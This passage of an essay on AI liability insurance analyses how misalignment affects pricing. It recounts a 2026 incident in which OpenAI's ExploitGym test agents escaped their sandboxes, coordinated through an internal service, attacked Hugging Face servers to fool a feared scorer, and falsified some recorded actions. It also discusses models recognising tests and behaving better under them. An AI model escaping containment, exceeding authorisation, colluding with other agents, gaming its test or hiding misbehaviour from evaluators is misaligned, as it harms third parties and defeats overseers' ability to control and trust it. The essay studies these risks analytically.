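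Countries also disagree about which injuries count. If a companion chatbot causes serious distress to 100 people a year, and courts award $50,000 per person in one country and nothing in another, the expected claims are $5 million a year in the first and zero in the second, although the users suffer equally. Claims also depend on whose consent the law requires. If the law lets an employer consent for its staff, software that watches them all day produces no claims, however much they hate it. If every employee has to consent, the same software could produce thousands of claims.

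For most ordinary harm, inheriting these choices is reasonable. Legislatures made them in public, voters can change them, and hospitals and railways already operate under them. *Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) goes further and proposes building legal norms into AI agents themselves. In its simulation, a self-driving car has to choose between staying in its lane until a solid line ends and crossing the line at once to let an emergency vehicle pass. The car's preferences depend on the legal context. This approach suits traffic, where the law has many rules about who should give way, but it helps much less with conduct that the law allows.

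### Lawful outcomes

In a hypothetical case, a company's AI system does exactly what its owners ask. It designs better products than rivals do, wins government contracts, writes persuasive lobbying material, and makes generous offers for land, newspapers and competitors' shares. Competition law might block some of the purchases, but a company can lawfully become dominant by being better at its business. After fifteen years, the owners control most of the economy. Everyone who sold to them chose to, so almost nobody has a legal claim.

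An insurer would charge this company very little, and even less as the system became more obedient, because an obedient system causes fewer accidents. The lower premium would reward the technical part of alignment, but the normative part would not affect the price. As with other harms that have no legal claimant, a legislature could create a new right to sue or a tax, and insurers could then include the added cost in the premium. But the legislature would first have to decide how much power is too much, which is the kind of question pricing was supposed to avoid. By then, the company's owners might have a lot of influence over the answer.

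### Aims as an underwriting variable

The motor analogy has a different weakness when applied to technical alignment. Motor insurers can ignore most of what drivers value because nearly all drivers want to arrive without crashing, and insurers generally refuse to pay the few who crash on purpose. An insurer of AI agents can't assume that the agents' aims are as harmless.

The insurer doesn't have to settle whether an agent has real desires. For its purposes, an agent is "trying" to do something if it looks for another route to the same result whenever somebody blocks the first one. Misalignment then becomes part of the calculation:

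Expected loss = tasks × P(forbidden route) × P(controls fail | forbidden route) × cost

Suppose a company's agents do 1 million tasks a year and take a forbidden route in 1 task out of 10,000. If they do so by accident, the company's controls fail to stop them 1% of the time. At $100,000 per failure, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. If the agents are trying to get past the controls, they look for gaps, and the controls might fail 20% of the time. The expected loss is then $2 million a year, even though the agents take forbidden routes just as often. The cost of each failure also depends on what the agents do after getting past the controls.

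### The attack on Hugging Face

All of these effects appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI system must break into software using one specified flaw. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated computing environments, called sandboxes, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the agents could do. The agents escaped through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used login credentials they found exposed on the internet, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

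OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

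The agents seem to have been trying to pass their test, not to harm Hugging Face. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks soon worked out how to generate the secret codes that prove success. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that a scorer would check their records and reject any code obtained by cheating. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, which led them to Hugging Face.

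An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators did not check these results in detail. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents feared, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had. An underwriter would therefore have had to consider what the agents believed about their test as well as their goals.

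Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. Very few held back, although one that could have rebooted or deleted Hugging Face's machines decided against it. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Agents with the same access and a destructive aim could have done far more damage, so an insurer could not have estimated the cost from access alone.

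The agents' decisions were also highly correlated. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. If each had independently had a 1% chance of joining, an insurer would have expected about five to join. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others. Motor insurers rarely face this kind of correlation, because one driver's bad decision seldom leads hundreds of others to do the same within hours.

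OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. In this case, technical misalignment led directly to the kind of loss a liability insurer might have to pay for.

### What an underwriter could have known

OpenAI's investigation identified some factors that an insurer could use to price risk, much as a motor insurer uses age and mileage. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses in its products. An expected loss of $10 million under test conditions might therefore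 be less than $100,000 in a product. But OpenAI measured this reduction after the attack and describes some of the experiments as preliminary.

Before the attack, an underwriter could have found a general warning in public. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. The more specific warnings were inside OpenAI:

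| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left one another notes in Artifactory and used a flaw in it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed some of the activity |
| 27 June | Set off an alarm by scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced it to the ExploitGym test and advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4 to 5 July | Overloaded Artifactory, after taking administrator-level control of it | Staff took it offline, then rebuilt it and blocked the known flaws |
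| 7 to 8 July | Built a new message board in the rebuilt service | Restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July; detected suspicious activity on 19 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several of these signs. If OpenAI had held an insurance policy that required it to report such events, the insurer would have had good reason to demand a longer pause after 5 July. A questionnaire would have been less useful, because OpenAI couldn't have disclosed what it hadn't noticed. The company says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents hadn't understood the significance of the agents' messages, and that it discovered how much cheating had risen during training only when it reviewed old records.

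With full disclosure, the underwriter would still have had to guess the size of the loss. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. Even one of the outside investigators was surprised, as the title of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* indicates. A policy priced only on OpenAI's released products would have missed most of the risk, because about 95% of the agents ran on a research prototype that the company did not plan to release.

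Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed how visible the danger was in May and June. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the official starting date, but almost all the records they reviewed came from 7 July or later.

### When a model recognises the test

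An insurer would prefer to discover an agent's aims by testing it before it causes a loss, but models can often tell a test from real work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) assembled 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real work. Random guessing would score 50%. The 12 models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

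This benchmark measures only whether models can recognise a test, but other experiments suggest that some models also act differently when they do. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, and separate work by Anthropic, in which a model misbehaved more when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. An insurer that relied on the original test results would have underestimated the risk.

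The error can be large. Suppose an agent does 100,000 tasks a year. When it takes a task to be real, it breaks a rule in 1 case out of 10,000, at a cost of $50,000. When it takes a task to be a test, it never breaks one. It also mistakes 10% of its real work for tests, so it breaks nine rules a year and causes $450,000 of losses. The insurer's estimate depends on how many of its tests the agent recognises:

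| Share of tests the agent recognises | Violations a year predicted from tests | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | $500,000 | $450,000 |
| 50% | 5 | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| 80% | 2 | $100,000 | $450,000 |
| 95% | 0.5 | $25,000 | $450,000 |

If each new version of the agent recognises more tests, the premium will keep falling even though the agent behaves no better at work. Selection makes this worse. Developers tend to fix the misbehaviour they see in tests, so the misbehaviour that remains at release is more likely to be the kind tests don't reveal.

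Tests can also overstate a model's risk. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences. The Hugging Face agents were also being tested, and OpenAI's later experiments suggest they would have behaved much better in its products. An insurer that overestimates risk and charges too much loses customers, but one that charges too little attracts customers whose claims it can't afford.

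No single correction will fix the estimates, because models can recognise tests in different ways. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different kinds affect behaviour differently, so a single figure for how much researchers have suppressed awareness is an unreliable target.

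### A measure without a cure

Defenders of pricing can reply that an AI insurer needs only a reliable measure of misalignment, just as a life insurer can charge a smoker more without knowing how to make him stop. The AI insurer also does not need the universal safety test that the undecidability proofs rule out.

This reply works only if test results predict what a system does outside the test, or are at least wrong by the same factor for every system. If every agent in the example recognised 80% of tests, insurers would soon notice that claims were about 4.5 times their forecasts and could raise prices to match. But an agent that recognises 95% of tests looks ten times as safe as one that recognises 50%, although each causes $450,000 of losses. The spread of scores in EvalDetectBench suggests that real models differ in how well they recognise tests.

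More realistic tests would help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared traditional evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with simulations of its ordinary use. On three measures of test awareness, the rates in the simulations were within 2.6 times the rates in actual use, much closer than the rates in the traditional evaluations. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the simulations predict losses equally well.

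The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, adds that a result can still be valid when the model suspects it is being tested. If a strange task causes the suspicion, it would probably do so in real use too, so the result still represents the model's real behaviour. Results become misleading when the model reacts to something that exists only in the test environment.

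The measure also has to cover severe misbehaviour, for which the evidence is weakest. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether agents would have done worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. It says this could take weeks or months. The Hugging Face investigation covered neither question.

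Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 very long records. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no specific case of the model lying but could not rule it out. In about 7% of the records, agents had also falsified some of their recorded actions, apparently to test the technique on a small scale. An insurer using such records would face the same problem as the payment company, whose checker shared its agent's blind spots.

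### Paying for the research

Moreira Tomei and colleagues make a more ambitious claim, that market incentives to reduce risk can bring funding to safety research, which could produce better measures of misalignment and, eventually, ways to reduce it. Suppose five developers each bought the $2 billion catastrophic policy from the earlier example, at $200 million a year. If insurers spent 5% of the premiums on research, the budget would be $50 million a year. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, so this budget would pay for the credits for about 125 similar investigations.

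Insurers are reluctant to sell cover until they have the measures it would fund. A legal mandate could start the process with crude premiums, but the results would have to come quickly enough to apply to the systems developers were releasing by then.

Insurers would also have to choose to fund research that reduces misalignment, and their incentives may favor other work. Suppose $50 million spent on stronger sandboxes would cut next year's claims by $80 million, while the same sum spent on understanding why agents cheat would cut them by $10 million next year and by much more over the following twenty years. An insurer that sells one-year policies has good reason to fund the sandboxes. They would be useful, and OpenAI's plan after the attack includes them alongside monitoring and better alignment training. But a sandbox doesn't change what an agent is trying to do, so losses stay low only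 as long as the sandbox contains it. Studying whose values AI systems should serve would not reduce any insurer's claims.

Insurers that fund research from premiums also need a reliable measure to tell whether the research worked. If a new training method raised the share of tests an agent recognised from 50% to 95%, the agent's predicted loss would fall from $250,000 to $25,000. The insurer would probably call the method a success and require other developers to use it, even though the actual loss stayed at $450,000.
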